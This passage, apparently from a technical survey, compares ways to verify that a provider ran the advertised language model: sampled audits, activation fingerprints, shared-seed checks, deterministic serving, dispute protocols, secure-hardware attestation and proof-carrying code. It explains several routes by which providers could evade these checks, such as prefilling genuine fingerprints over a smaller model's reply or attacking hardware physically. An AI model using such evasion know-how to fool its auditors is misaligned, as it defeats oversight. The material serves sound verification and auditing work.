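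Most customers then receive a reply with no proof, and their protection comes from the provider's fear of being caught. *Seal, Then Sample* gives the condition for this to work on a provider that cares only about its expected profit. Let *g* be the gain from cheating on one request, *a* the chance of an audit, *p* the chance that the audit detects the cheating, and *F* the fine. Cheating loses money on average if

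*a* × *p* × *F* > *g*.

With full proofs, the chance *p* that an audit catches cheating is almost 1, so if the auditor checks 1% of requests, the fine must exceed 100 times the gain from cheating. With the 70B settings and only one wrong piece, *p* is 3/161. The fine must then exceed 53.7 times the gain if the auditor checks every request, and 537 times if it checks one in ten.

Such fines are easy to set when a provider's motive for cheating is to save on computing. Running a 4,096-token text through Qwen2.5-32B costs about a seventh of a cent, so a provider can't save more than that by substituting another model. If 1% of requests are audited, a fine of 15 cents for each substitution detected would be enough. Anchuri and colleagues suggest a related arrangement, where customers pay only for results that pass the check.

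Fines are a much less reliable deterrent when the provider or an intruder wants to change a particular answer. Someone who influences one large payment or medical decision may gain millions of times what the request cost to run, and a 1% audit rate leaves a 99% chance that nobody checks that answer. A customer who depends on one specific answer therefore needs a full proof of it.

The condition also assumes that someone can enforce the fine and that honest providers rarely fail an audit. If a service runs a floating-point model but proves an integer version, the auditor would have to drop the fines or tolerate some failures. Either would make it easier for a dishonest provider to cheat.

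## How cheap is checking by recomputation, fingerprints or disputes?

An auditor who has a model's weights can run the model again instead of relying on a full or sampled proof. This second run is a prefill, so it takes less GPU time than the first. Comparing the results is harder, because two runs rarely produce exactly the same numbers, even when both are done honestly.

### Why the second run costs less

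To generate one token, a GPU reads every active weight from memory and does only two operations with it. A GPU running a model with 70 billion parameters reads 140 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times to write a 1,000-token reply for one customer. A prefill processes all 1,000 tokens together, so the GPU reads each weight once and spends its time on arithmetic instead of waiting for memory.

Estimates of how much a prefill saves over generating the text again vary widely. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at up to 100 times in the preprint but says only "significantly faster" in the conference version. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts it at three to five times. Both figures can be right, because the saving depends on how many customers a GPU serves at once. A GPU that generates for one customer wastes most of its capacity, and Solberg's engine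 for Qwen2.5-32B processes a finished text about 118 times faster than it writes one. A busy server generates for many customers at once and uses each reading of the weights for all of them, so a prefill saves much less.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which strangers run models for one another. It gives the lowest cost estimate for a check, about 1% of the cost of the original run. Its formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and reply, so it gives 1% only when the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. The formula also leaves the reply tokens out of the checker's work, although the checker has to process them too. For a busy service, it is safer to assume that a check costs 20% to 33% as much as generating the reply.

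A prefill lowers the cost of checking but doesn't change how that cost grows. The checker still does every operation of the original run, so its work increases with the number of active parameters and the length of the text. The time needed to check a succinct certificate, by contrast, would hardly increase.

### Why identical requests give different numbers

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the software version, the number of GPUs that share the model and the shape of the data.

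The shape changes from moment to moment because a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many customers are waiting. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who say this variation is the main reason the same service gives different answers to the same prompt. They add that it also affects services running on ordinary processors. In some mixture-of-experts models, other customers' tokens can also influence which experts process a given token.

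Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring token. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too, so a checker should feed the provider's own text through the model and compare the numbers at each position, rather than generate a second reply and compare the two. The remaining differences are small, and the checker can either tolerate them or require the provider to eliminate them.

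### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

TOPLOC uses a fingerprint of the model's activations that changes only a little when the activations do. A cryptographic hash would be useless here because it changes completely when a single bit changes. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer, from which the model computes its token probabilities. Ong and colleagues chose large values because rounding affects them least. Most serious errors arise when two nearly equal numbers cancel, leaving a tiny value or exactly zero.

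Storing the positions of the 128 values would take more space than the values, so the provider instead computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the position as input and the value as output. Its 128 coefficients take two bytes each and the modulus for the arithmetic takes another two, for a total of 258 bytes. The complete hidden states for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes.

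The checker runs a prefill, finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. A floating-point number consists of an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. For 16-bit models, the check fails if more than 90 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the values with matching exponents differ by more than 10 on average or 8 at the median. Honest runs stayed well within these limits. Across different GPUs and attention software, they had at most 28 mismatched exponents and an average mantissa difference of at most 6.3.

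In the main test, Ong and colleagues generated 2,048 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts with four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, then checked each model's output against all four. Output always passed when checked against the model that wrote it and failed against the other three. The check also detected three hidden system prompts and 16-bit runs presented as 32-bit ones.

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed cheats, but a true error rate of up to about 0.15% could produce no errors in 2,000 trials. They also chose the thresholds after looking at error statistics from some of the same experiments. Most of the substitutions they tested were large. The results of eight-bit arithmetic were so close to those of 16-bit that a checker might need the same hardware and attention software as the provider to tell them apart. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC, with its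 single threshold, fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

A more basic weakness is that the fingerprint shows that someone ran the right model on the text, but not that this model wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the reply, run the large model once over the finished text and submit genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing, because the provider still has to run the right model. But that run is a prefill, which costs a fraction of what generation does, so the provider could still save money.

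### Sharing the random seed

To rule out this cheat, the checker has to confirm how the provider picked each token. Most serving software adds random noise to the model's score for every possible token and picks the highest total, a method called the Gumbel-max trick. A random-number generator produces the noise from a starting number called the seed. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method, Token-DiFR, in which the provider and the checker use the same seed and so add the same noise.

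Suppose the checker gets totals of 5.30 for "cat" and 5.29 for "dog", but the provider's reply contains "dog". Rounding can easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the total for "dog" were only 3.1, the gap of 2.2 would be suspicious. With Token-DiFR, the provider sends only the reply, and the checker caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, so the gap is usually zero.

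Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters in nine configurations each, with about a million output tokens per configuration. They measured accuracy as AUC, which is 1 when the scores separate honest from dishonest batches perfectly and 0.5 when they do no better than chance. They considered only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches.

Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting an 8-bit cache for attention keys and values took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At three dollars per million tokens, rerunning 300 tokens costs about a tenth of a cent, so an auditor can afford regular checks. A simpler test, which needs no shared seed and measures the text's probability under the model, needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect quantization. A provider can also defeat that test by adjusting the temperature,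 which controls how much noise the software adds.

The results were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was then hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, though a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the hardware matched. An auditor who accepts many kinds of honest setup will therefore find it harder to detect dishonest providers.

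An average over hundreds of tokens can also hide one altered word. That word would usually produce a large gap, so an auditor concerned about single answers should check the largest gaps as well as the average. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large gaps helps detect occasional sampling errors.

At temperature zero, sampling has no randomness, so anyone with the weights can audit a provider without its cooperation. But a dishonest provider might run the advertised model only for temperature-zero requests. According to the 2026 conference version of *DiFR*, shared seeds let an auditor check any logged request later, at any temperature.

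Activation-DiFR, a second method by Karvonen and colleagues, sends fingerprints as TOPLOC does but compresses the activations with a random matrix that both sides know. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and sends 25% to 75% less data than existing fingerprints. It needs about 0.3 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 for Llama 3.1 8B on matching GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with different GPUs on each side, it needs 7.25 bytes per token to reach the same AUC, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. It can't show how the provider picked the tokens either, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it with Token-DiFR.

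### Serving that always gives the same numbers

A provider can also remove the variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a system deterministic if requests with the same prompt and initial random state always get bit-for-bit identical scores, whatever else the server is doing.

They found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, don't always achieve this. One of their tests compares the scores from token-by-token generation with those from a prefill, as a checker does. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in all 384 comparisons with vLLM's mode, but in only three with one configuration of SGLang. On Gemma 3 4B, the best of four configurations matched in 192.

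The serving engine Vosti fixes the order of every addition according to the model and hardware, so load can't change that order. It reuses stored keys and values only when all preceding tokens are identical. Computer-checked proofs cover the code that schedules requests and manages the cache, and a separate program verifies that the GPU code performs matching operations in the same order. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

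Determinism slows generation. On an H200 GPU, Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but it is slower than the default modes of both programs. Determinism is also guaranteed only for one fixed combination of hardware, software and number format, so the checker needs the same setup as the provider. Qin and colleagues point out that determinism doesn't guarantee correctness, since an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic. The checker must therefore check separately that the agreed software runs the model correctly.

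In return, the checker needs no thresholds. It can require an exact match and reject a reply over a single altered token, so this form of rerunning works for individual answers as well as batches.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

All these checks need someone with enough hardware for the whole model. A client without it can give the same job to two providers and step in only if their results differ. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this idea, called refereed delegation, to neural networks. Suppose two providers train the same model for 10,000 steps and end up with different weights. A referee, who may be the client, settles the dispute as follows:

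1. Each provider sends hashes of 100 checkpoints, one for every 100 steps. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which the hashes differ. The providers still agreed at the checkpoint before it, so they must have diverged in the 100 steps between.
2. Both providers rerun those 100 steps and send a hash for each. The referee now knows the first step on which they disagree.
3. Each provider breaks that step down into operations, such as matrix products, and sends a hash for each operation that covers its type, inputs and outputs. The referee confirms that these hashes combine into the one from the previous round, which stops a provider from changing its story.
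4. The referee asks for the details of the first operation whose hashes differ. If the providers disagree about the type of operation, the model's specification settles it. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to a checkpoint or an earlier operation on which they agreed.
5. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that one operation and rejects any provider whose result is wrong.

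The same procedure works for inference. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and can split a large matrix product further to save memory. With 100 checkpoints per round, the providers repeat about 1% of the training, compared with just over 5% for 20 checkpoints. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 checkpoints take a few terabytes of storage, while 20 take a few hundred gigabytes.

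The main computational overhead is that two providers do every job, even when no dispute arises. They also have to get identical results on different hardware, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions across types of GPU. RepOps increases inference time for Llama 3.1 8B by 98%, so the two providers together use about four times as much GPU time as one ordinary run.

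RepOps's fourfold overhead is far below FlashProve's proving overhead of 72. However, it is measured relative to 32-bit arithmetic, the only kind RepOps supports, while providers normally use faster formats with 16 bits or fewer. RepOps also guarantees identical results only when each provider uses a single GPU, which rules out frontier models for now.

Checking by dispute requires at least one honest provider. If both return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. If they return different false results, the referee may reject one and accept the other. Two providers that rent machines in the same data centre could also suffer the same fault. A company with secret weights would also have to give them to an independent second provider.

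Anchuri and colleagues describe a dispute protocol for inference in which the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's size. If each round halves the disputed part, narrowing a billion operations down to one takes about 30 rounds.

In VeriLLM, each checker in a group reruns the reply by prefill. Most replies are honest, so a lazy checker could save money by approving everything. Each checker must therefore commit to randomly chosen activations from its own rerun before it sees anyone else's. A party that disagrees with the verdict can appeal once to a newly drawn group. Wang and colleagues argue that one appeal is enough if most checkers in the whole network are honest, even if most in a particular group are not.

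### Dividing the work between client and servers

A client can also split a request between two servers so that neither can read it. In the simplest case, the client wants to multiply a secret list of numbers *x* by a public matrix *M*. It sends random numbers *r* to one server and *x* − *r* to the other. Each server multiplies what it receives by *M*, and the client adds the two answers to get *Mr* + *M*(*x* − *r*) = *Mx*.

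*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a two-server protocol for private inference that also lets the client verify the result, using data that the model's owner publishes with the weights. A client of Llama 2 70B stores 179 megabytes instead of the 140 gigabytes it would need to run the model. The servers do no work beyond ordinary inference, and the protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system for private inference that doesn't verify anything. The protocol works even if both servers try to cheat, as long as they don't collude. *Maverick* notes that whoever prepares the published data must also not collude with the server that does the computing.

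Maverick itself needs only one server. The client performs the smaller steps, including attention, and checks every matrix product that the server returns. Freivalds' check saves no work when a matrix is multiplied by a single vector, so for public weights Maverick encodes each weight matrix in advance with an error-correcting code. A single wrong number in the server's answer then changes a large share of the encoded answer, and the client can detect the error by testing a small random sample of entries.

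The client's work on each matrix grows with the matrix's width instead of the square of the width. At a width of 16,384, the client needs 7.27 milliseconds per product, including the time to hide its input, compared with 135.12 milliseconds to do the multiplication itself. When the client doesn't need to hide the prompt, a laptop without a separate graphics card gets 7 to 15 tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model, which it couldn't run alone. The method needs a fast connection (one gigabit per second in the test) and a lot of storage for the encoded data.

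### Checks from private inference

Some systems let a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read, either by encrypting the prompt or by splitting it among several parties. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this secrecy to test the provider. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and arranges attention so that these don't affect the rest. The provider returns scores for every position, and the user compares the scores for the hidden tokens with a table that a trusted party computed in advance.

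The comparison can detect even a single step of fine-tuning, which changed the scores by at least 471, while ordinary GPU variation changed them by at most 10.9 in total. But the provider can skip some tokens and hope that none of them are hidden ones. If it skips one position in a 100-token prompt with three hidden tokens, it misses the hidden tokens 97% of the time.

A second version therefore mixes one of 100 noise patterns into all the other tokens, and a small predictor identifies the pattern from the model's output with about 99% accuracy. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing its pattern. But if the predictor made independent errors on 1% of tokens, users would reject 72% of honest runs with 128 tokens, so the method needs a more accurate predictor or a more lenient rule.

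On Llama 2 7B with a 128-token prompt, this version took 22.1 seconds to generate one new token when two parties ran it with SIGMA, while zkLLM took 369.7 seconds to prove the same step. Pal and colleagues report a speed-up of about 15 times across all reply lengths. But zkLLM is no longer the fastest proof system. Sable is roughly 34 times faster than the private method per parameter and token, although it ran on a newer GPU and with a much longer text. The private method also requires that the two parties don't collude. Its remaining advantage over a proof is that neither party learns the prompt.

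### Costs and assumptions compared

The table lists only what each method adds to the reply itself. A dash means that there is no published figure.

| Method | Certificate or extra data | Checking cost | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | the seed | one prefill | holding the weights; thresholds from honest runs |
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | one prefill | holding the weights; the provider really sampled the text from the model |
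| Activation-DiFR | about 0.3 to 7 bytes per token for an 8-bit cache | one prefill | the same as for TOPLOC |
| Rerun with Vosti | the seed | one prefill | holding the weights; identical hardware and software |
| VeriLLM | hashes and sampled activations | one prefill per checker | an honest majority in the whole network |
| Verde | hashes | a second full run; in a dispute, also one operation by the referee | one honest provider; identical results on all hardware |
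| Two servers (Gupta and colleagues) | 179 MB stored for Llama 2 70B | – | servers that don't collude; honest setup |
| Maverick | the result of every matrix product | grows with the width of each matrix, plus attention | public weights; correct encoding, which anyone can check |
| Private inference (Pal and colleagues) | three hidden tokens and a noise pattern | 0.17 s per new token for Llama 2 7B | parties that don't collude; a trusted table and predictor |

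## Does attestation by secure hardware avoid the scaling problem?

The methods so far require somebody to prove, sample or repeat the computation. Secure hardware lets the customer check the machine instead. If a chip confirms that a server is running a known program with known weights, and nobody can tamper with that program, the customer has good reason to accept every reply the server sends.

The protected part of the server is called a trusted execution environment. In current systems it is usually a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer running inside a physical one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the server's operator never gets, and it detects attempts to alter the contents. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode, which extends the protection to the GPU and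 encrypts data traveling between the GPU and the processor.

### Checking a machine from a distance

The procedure for checking such a machine is called remote attestation. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for Intel processors and H100 GPUs, it works as follows:

1. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This hash is called a measurement, and any change to the software produces a different one.
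2. The virtual machine generates a public and a private key. The private key never leaves it.
3. The processor and the GPU each sign a report with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The processor's report also covers the public key.
4. An Intel service checks both reports and combines them into one signed statement.
5. The client checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published one, and confirms that the statement covers the server's public key. It then uses that key to set up an encrypted connection.

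Checking the public key stops a provider from presenting one machine's statement and answering from another, because the other machine doesn't have the private key.

The client now knows which machine sent the reply, but it can't prove this to anyone else. Both sides encrypt their messages with a shared key, so the client could have made up the reply. To convince an outside auditor, the machine has to sign a hash of the prompt and the reply with a key that the attestation covers. According to Phala's *Private Inference*, the company's service returns a signed receipt with every response.

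### Binding the weights

The measurement covers only what the machine loads at launch, and the weights normally come from disk later. A provider could start the approved software, load a smaller model and still get a valid statement.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells attested inference, closes this gap with a program called Modelwrap. It splits the weight files into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. The 32-byte root goes into the machine's startup settings, which the measurement includes. Whenever the serving software reads a block from disk, the operating system checks the block against the root and returns an error if the check fails. Signing the weight files would give weaker protection, because a dishonest operator could replace them between the signature check and loading.

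As with other commitments, the root of a secret model shows only that the weights haven't changed. Tinfoil also records the measurements of each release in a public, append-only log, which makes it harder to give one customer different software unnoticed.

Preparing the weights took about 4 minutes for a 183 GB model and 13 minutes for a 554 GB one, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, but the provider does this only once. The tree adds about 0.8% to the files. Loading the model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the checks add no time, but they also no longer protect the weights. The client then depends on the GPU's isolation and on serving software that doesn't let anyone replace the weights while it runs.

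### What grows with the model and the text

The signed statement contains a fixed list of hashes and settings, so its size doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the length of the text. In *OpenPcc*, the client's checks take 1.53 milliseconds, compared with 19 seconds to check Sable's certificate for a single 4,096-token text. Collecting the evidence takes about two seconds, but the resulting statement covers every request for five minutes. Over 100 requests, attestation averages about 22 milliseconds per request.

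A larger model may need more GPUs, and each GPU needs its own report, so the evidence grows with the number of chips. The main ongoing overhead, though, is that the model runs slightly slower.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one server with confidential computing on and off. Arithmetic inside the GPU was equally fast in both cases, and the delays came from communication. Each instruction from the processor to start a piece of work on the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and encrypting the traffic between GPUs reduced its bandwidth by 10% to 18%. A simulated generation step with 181 separate starts took 2.41 times as long with protection, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the starts into one.

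| B200 GPUs and software | Model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| One, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | under 1%, up to 6.5% for some long texts |
| Four, patched, 2,048-token replies | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1.5% |
| Eight, patched, 2,048-token replies | MiniMax-M2.7 | about 3% |
| Eight, patched, 256-token replies | MiniMax-M2.7 | 14% |
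| Eight, training | a dense 41-billion-parameter model | 13% |

The standard software was slow because it waited for each new token to travel back to the processor before starting the next step. The patches move this transfer into the background. The patches were not yet part of the standard releases, so a provider that only switches on confidential mode may see a slowdown closer to the one in the first row.

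Whether longer prompts increase the slowdown depends on how the GPUs divide the work. When the GPUs split each request's attention between them, the slowdown rose from 9.0% for 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000, because they exchanged more encrypted data. With a different model and each request's attention on a single GPU, the slowdown fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. Both tests used short replies. With longer replies and the settings that Asad and Grunseid recommend, there was no measurable slowdown for a 32,000-token prompt.

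Results for the older H100 vary just as much. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford, measured less than 1% added latency for a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, but a 22% loss of throughput for a 3-billion-parameter model with short texts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found throughput losses of 4% to 8% that shrank with longer inputs and larger batches, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, however, the slowdown grew for batches of 32 or more. Differences in serving software could explain the disagreement, since Asad and Grunseid's unpatched software also did worse with more simultaneous requests.

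*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports the highest H100 overheads, with about 21% added latency for Mistral-7B and 27% to 30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Qwen model is larger but uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it probably does too little arithmetic between communications to hide the delays. Even 30% is far below FlashProve's proving overhead, which is a factor of 72.

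None of these figures covers a model that spans several servers, as the largest ones may. Asad and Grunseid point out that confidential mode blocks the direct route between a server's network card and its GPU memory. Data has to go through the processors instead, and none of these studies measured how much that slows a large service.

### What the customer has to trust

Attestation avoids the work of proving, but the customer has to trust the chip's design and firmware, and its maker's control over the signing keys. Solberg could calculate a soundness error for Sable, but no such calculation exists for a chip. Someone who obtained a valid signing key could attest to any program and any model. The maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

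The hardware maker may also be the company whose service the customer wants to check. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple's private cloud because Apple designs the chips, runs the service and vouches for both. A service that runs on Intel and Nvidia hardware at least separates those roles. The Stanford prototype was meant to require trust only in AMD and Nvidia, but Biderman and colleagues ran it on a Microsoft Azure machine with closed-source virtualization code, so users of the demo had to trust Microsoft too.

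It is harder to protect against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers published attacks on Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments that require such access. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to stop these attacks. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 also excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what confidential mode protects against, as noze pointed out in August 2026. As of late 2026, customers therefore still have to trust whoever controls the building where the hardware is kept.

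This is a bigger weakness for auditing than for privacy. A hospital that sends patient records to a reputable cloud company mainly needs protection from remote intruders and curious staff, while an auditor who suspects a provider of swapping models needs protection from a party that may own the servers. Running the model in an independent company's data centre helps, because the provider would then need that company's cooperation to attack the hardware.

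The software can also fail, so a measurement is useful only if somebody has examined the program it identifies. According to *OpenPcc*, Google and Anthropic have published neither the source code nor the finished programs for their confidential designs, while Apple publishes the programs but only part of the source.

### Private inference services

Most companies that use attestation do so to keep prompts secret from the provider, a service known as private inference. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as running such systems in production. OpenAI announced a pilot on November 25, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that a small group of business customers has access and OpenAI has given no date for general release. The company hasn't published a price either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026).

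Secrecy makes it harder to watch for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a companion system that automatically looks for patterns across a customer's conversations. OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert, not the text.

Anthropic has published a design, but its public documents don't show a comparable service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks. In a related scheme summarised by noze, a server gives decryption keys only to machines with the right measurement. Anthropic called that scheme a sketch of early research.

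Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Tinfoil make attestation their selling point, but their share of the market is small. Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that attested providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through the model marketplace OpenRouter each day.

Two of these providers had security breaches in November 2026. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker exploited flaws in the software and ran malicious code inside the protected machine. Attestation can't prevent a breach like NEAR AI's, because the flawed program was the approved one. Code running inside the machine could also change replies, so such a flaw threatens the certificate as well as the customer's privacy.

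Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025. Volunteers do much of the remaining review work and sometimes miss flaws. A reviewer of NEAR AI's software had flagged part of the problem in August but not the other flaws the attack also needed. A weakness in the encryption used by Venice, a reseller, went unnoticed in four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own.

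### Trusting a smaller chip

A hybrid design can keep the GPU outside the trusted hardware. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) did this before confidential GPUs existed, when Intel's secure enclaves had only 128 MB of protected memory and an ordinary GPU ran the same neural networks at least 50 times faster. The enclave sends the matrix products to an untrusted GPU, verifies the results with Freivalds' check and computes the nonlinear steps itself. In VGG16, an image-recognition network, those steps are only about 1.5% of the computation.

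Freivalds' check normally saves nothing when a matrix multiplies a single vector, but an enclave can keep secrets from the GPU, and this makes a shortcut possible. For each weight matrix *W*, the enclave picks a secret random vector *s* and computes *Ws* once, in advance. When the GPU returns *y* as the product of an input *x* and *W*, the enclave tests whether

*y* · *s* = *x* · (*Ws*).

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. With Slalom's field, a wrong *y* passes with a probability as low as one in 17 million, and a second secret vector squares that probability. The enclave can reuse *s* for later inputs, but the bound on total error grows with each use.

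Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second as the enclave alone. When the enclave also hid the inputs from the GPU by adding random numbers to them, Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many. An unprotected GPU was still at least 2.5 times faster than Slalom at its best.

The saving in multiplications would be even larger for a language model. With Llama-2-70B's layer sizes, the enclave would need about 13 million multiplications per token to check the products with the weights, while computing them takes about 70 billion. Moving the data is the bottleneck, because the GPU would have to send the enclave about 27 MB of results per token, at four bytes per number. The shortcut also doesn't work for attention, which multiplies tables that change with every text, so the enclave can't prepare for them in advance. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* divides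 the work in the same way for language models. The customer no longer has to trust the GPU, but still has to trust the secure processor and whoever has physical control of it.

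## What does it cost to certify that an answer or a model is correct?

Proofs, reruns and attestation certify where an answer came from. A customer may care more about whether the answer is right, and a regulator may want to know how the model behaves on untested inputs. The cost of certifying each of these depends on different factors.

Suppose a language model gives 2 as the greatest common divisor of 240 and 46. Certifying that this model produced the answer takes work that grows with the model's active parameters and the length of the text. To certify that the answer is right, the model only has to output two more numbers, −9 and 47. A customer can then check that 2 divides both 240 and 46, and that 240 × (−9) + 46 × 47 = 2. Any number that divides both 240 and 46 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 2 and can't be larger than 2.

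This check takes a few operations, whatever the size of the model that found the answer, but it covers only one pair of numbers. Testing whether the model is right about every pair of numbers up to 10,000 would mean running it 100 million times, once for each pair.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of shipping a program together with a proof about it dates from the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system's kernel, the part with full control of the machine, to run programs from strangers safely and at full speed. Their method, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

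1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It describes which parts of memory a program may read or write, what the program can take for granted when it starts, and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The program's author runs a fixed procedure over the machine code. This produces a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
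3. The author proves the formula and ships the proof with the code.
4. The kernel computes the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof fits. It can then run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

In one example, the kernel keeps a table of entries, each with a tag and a data word. A program may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. Necula and Lee wrote a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the data word when the tag allows it. The procedure for step 2 starts at the last instruction and works backwards. Every read adds the condition that the address is readable, every write adds the condition that it is writable, and every branch adds a condition for each path. The resulting formula covers every starting address and every state of memory that the policy permits. Checking its proof took 1.4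 milliseconds on a 175 MHz workstation.

Tampering with the code almost always changes the formula so that the proof no longer matches it. If the proof still matches, the altered program is also safe. The method needs no cryptography and has no soundness error, but the kernel's owner has to trust the policy, the procedure that produces the formula, and the checker.

The main test used packet filters, short programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants to see.

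| Packet filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code and proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| Packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| Packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |
| Packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |

The longest filter had about six times as many instructions as the shortest, but its file was only 2.7 times as large and took three times as long to check. The proofs were about three times the size of the code. The kernel checked each filter only once. The usual alternative was to run filters in an interpreter that tested every memory access, which made them about ten times slower. For the filter that looked at one port, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets, or just over a second of traffic on the test network. By contrast, each certificate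 for a model output covers only one reply or batch.

A simple theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find the proofs, and sometimes needed a person to supply a fact about arithmetic. These filters contain no loops. For a loop, the formula needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula has the code's author supply the invariants with the code.

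### Shorter proofs and smaller checkers

According to the *CSE 227* lecture notes, proof length in the original prototype could grow exponentially with program size. Branches may cause this growth, because the formula for a branch contains a separate formula for each path. If the paths rejoin, the rest of the program appears in both. After twenty such branches in a row, the formula contains about a million copies of whatever follows.

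Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) demonstrated a compiler that turns Java programs into machine code and proves that the code follows Java's typing rules. These proofs are long but repetitive, so Necula (2001), in *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, replaced each one with a string of bits. The checker is a simple theorem prover that uses the bits to choose a step whenever several are possible. For Java programs of up to 100,000 lines, the bits took up 15% as much space as the machine code and less than a tenth as much as the full proofs.

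A shorter proof leaves more work for the checker, and a bug in the checker can let an unsafe program through. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) accepted somewhat longer proofs to keep the checker simple. They reduced the code a user must trust to under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 for an earlier proof-carrying system for Java. About 1,865 of those lines define what "safe" means, mostly by describing how the processor works. A mistake in that description would let the checker accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

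### Programs and theorems from AI models

None of these checks depends on who wrote the program or found the proof, so an AI model can do both. In mathematics, too, a model can write a proof in Lean, the language of FlashProve's security proofs, and a small program at Lean's core then checks it. Checking the same proof would take just as long if a model with ten times as many parameters had found it.

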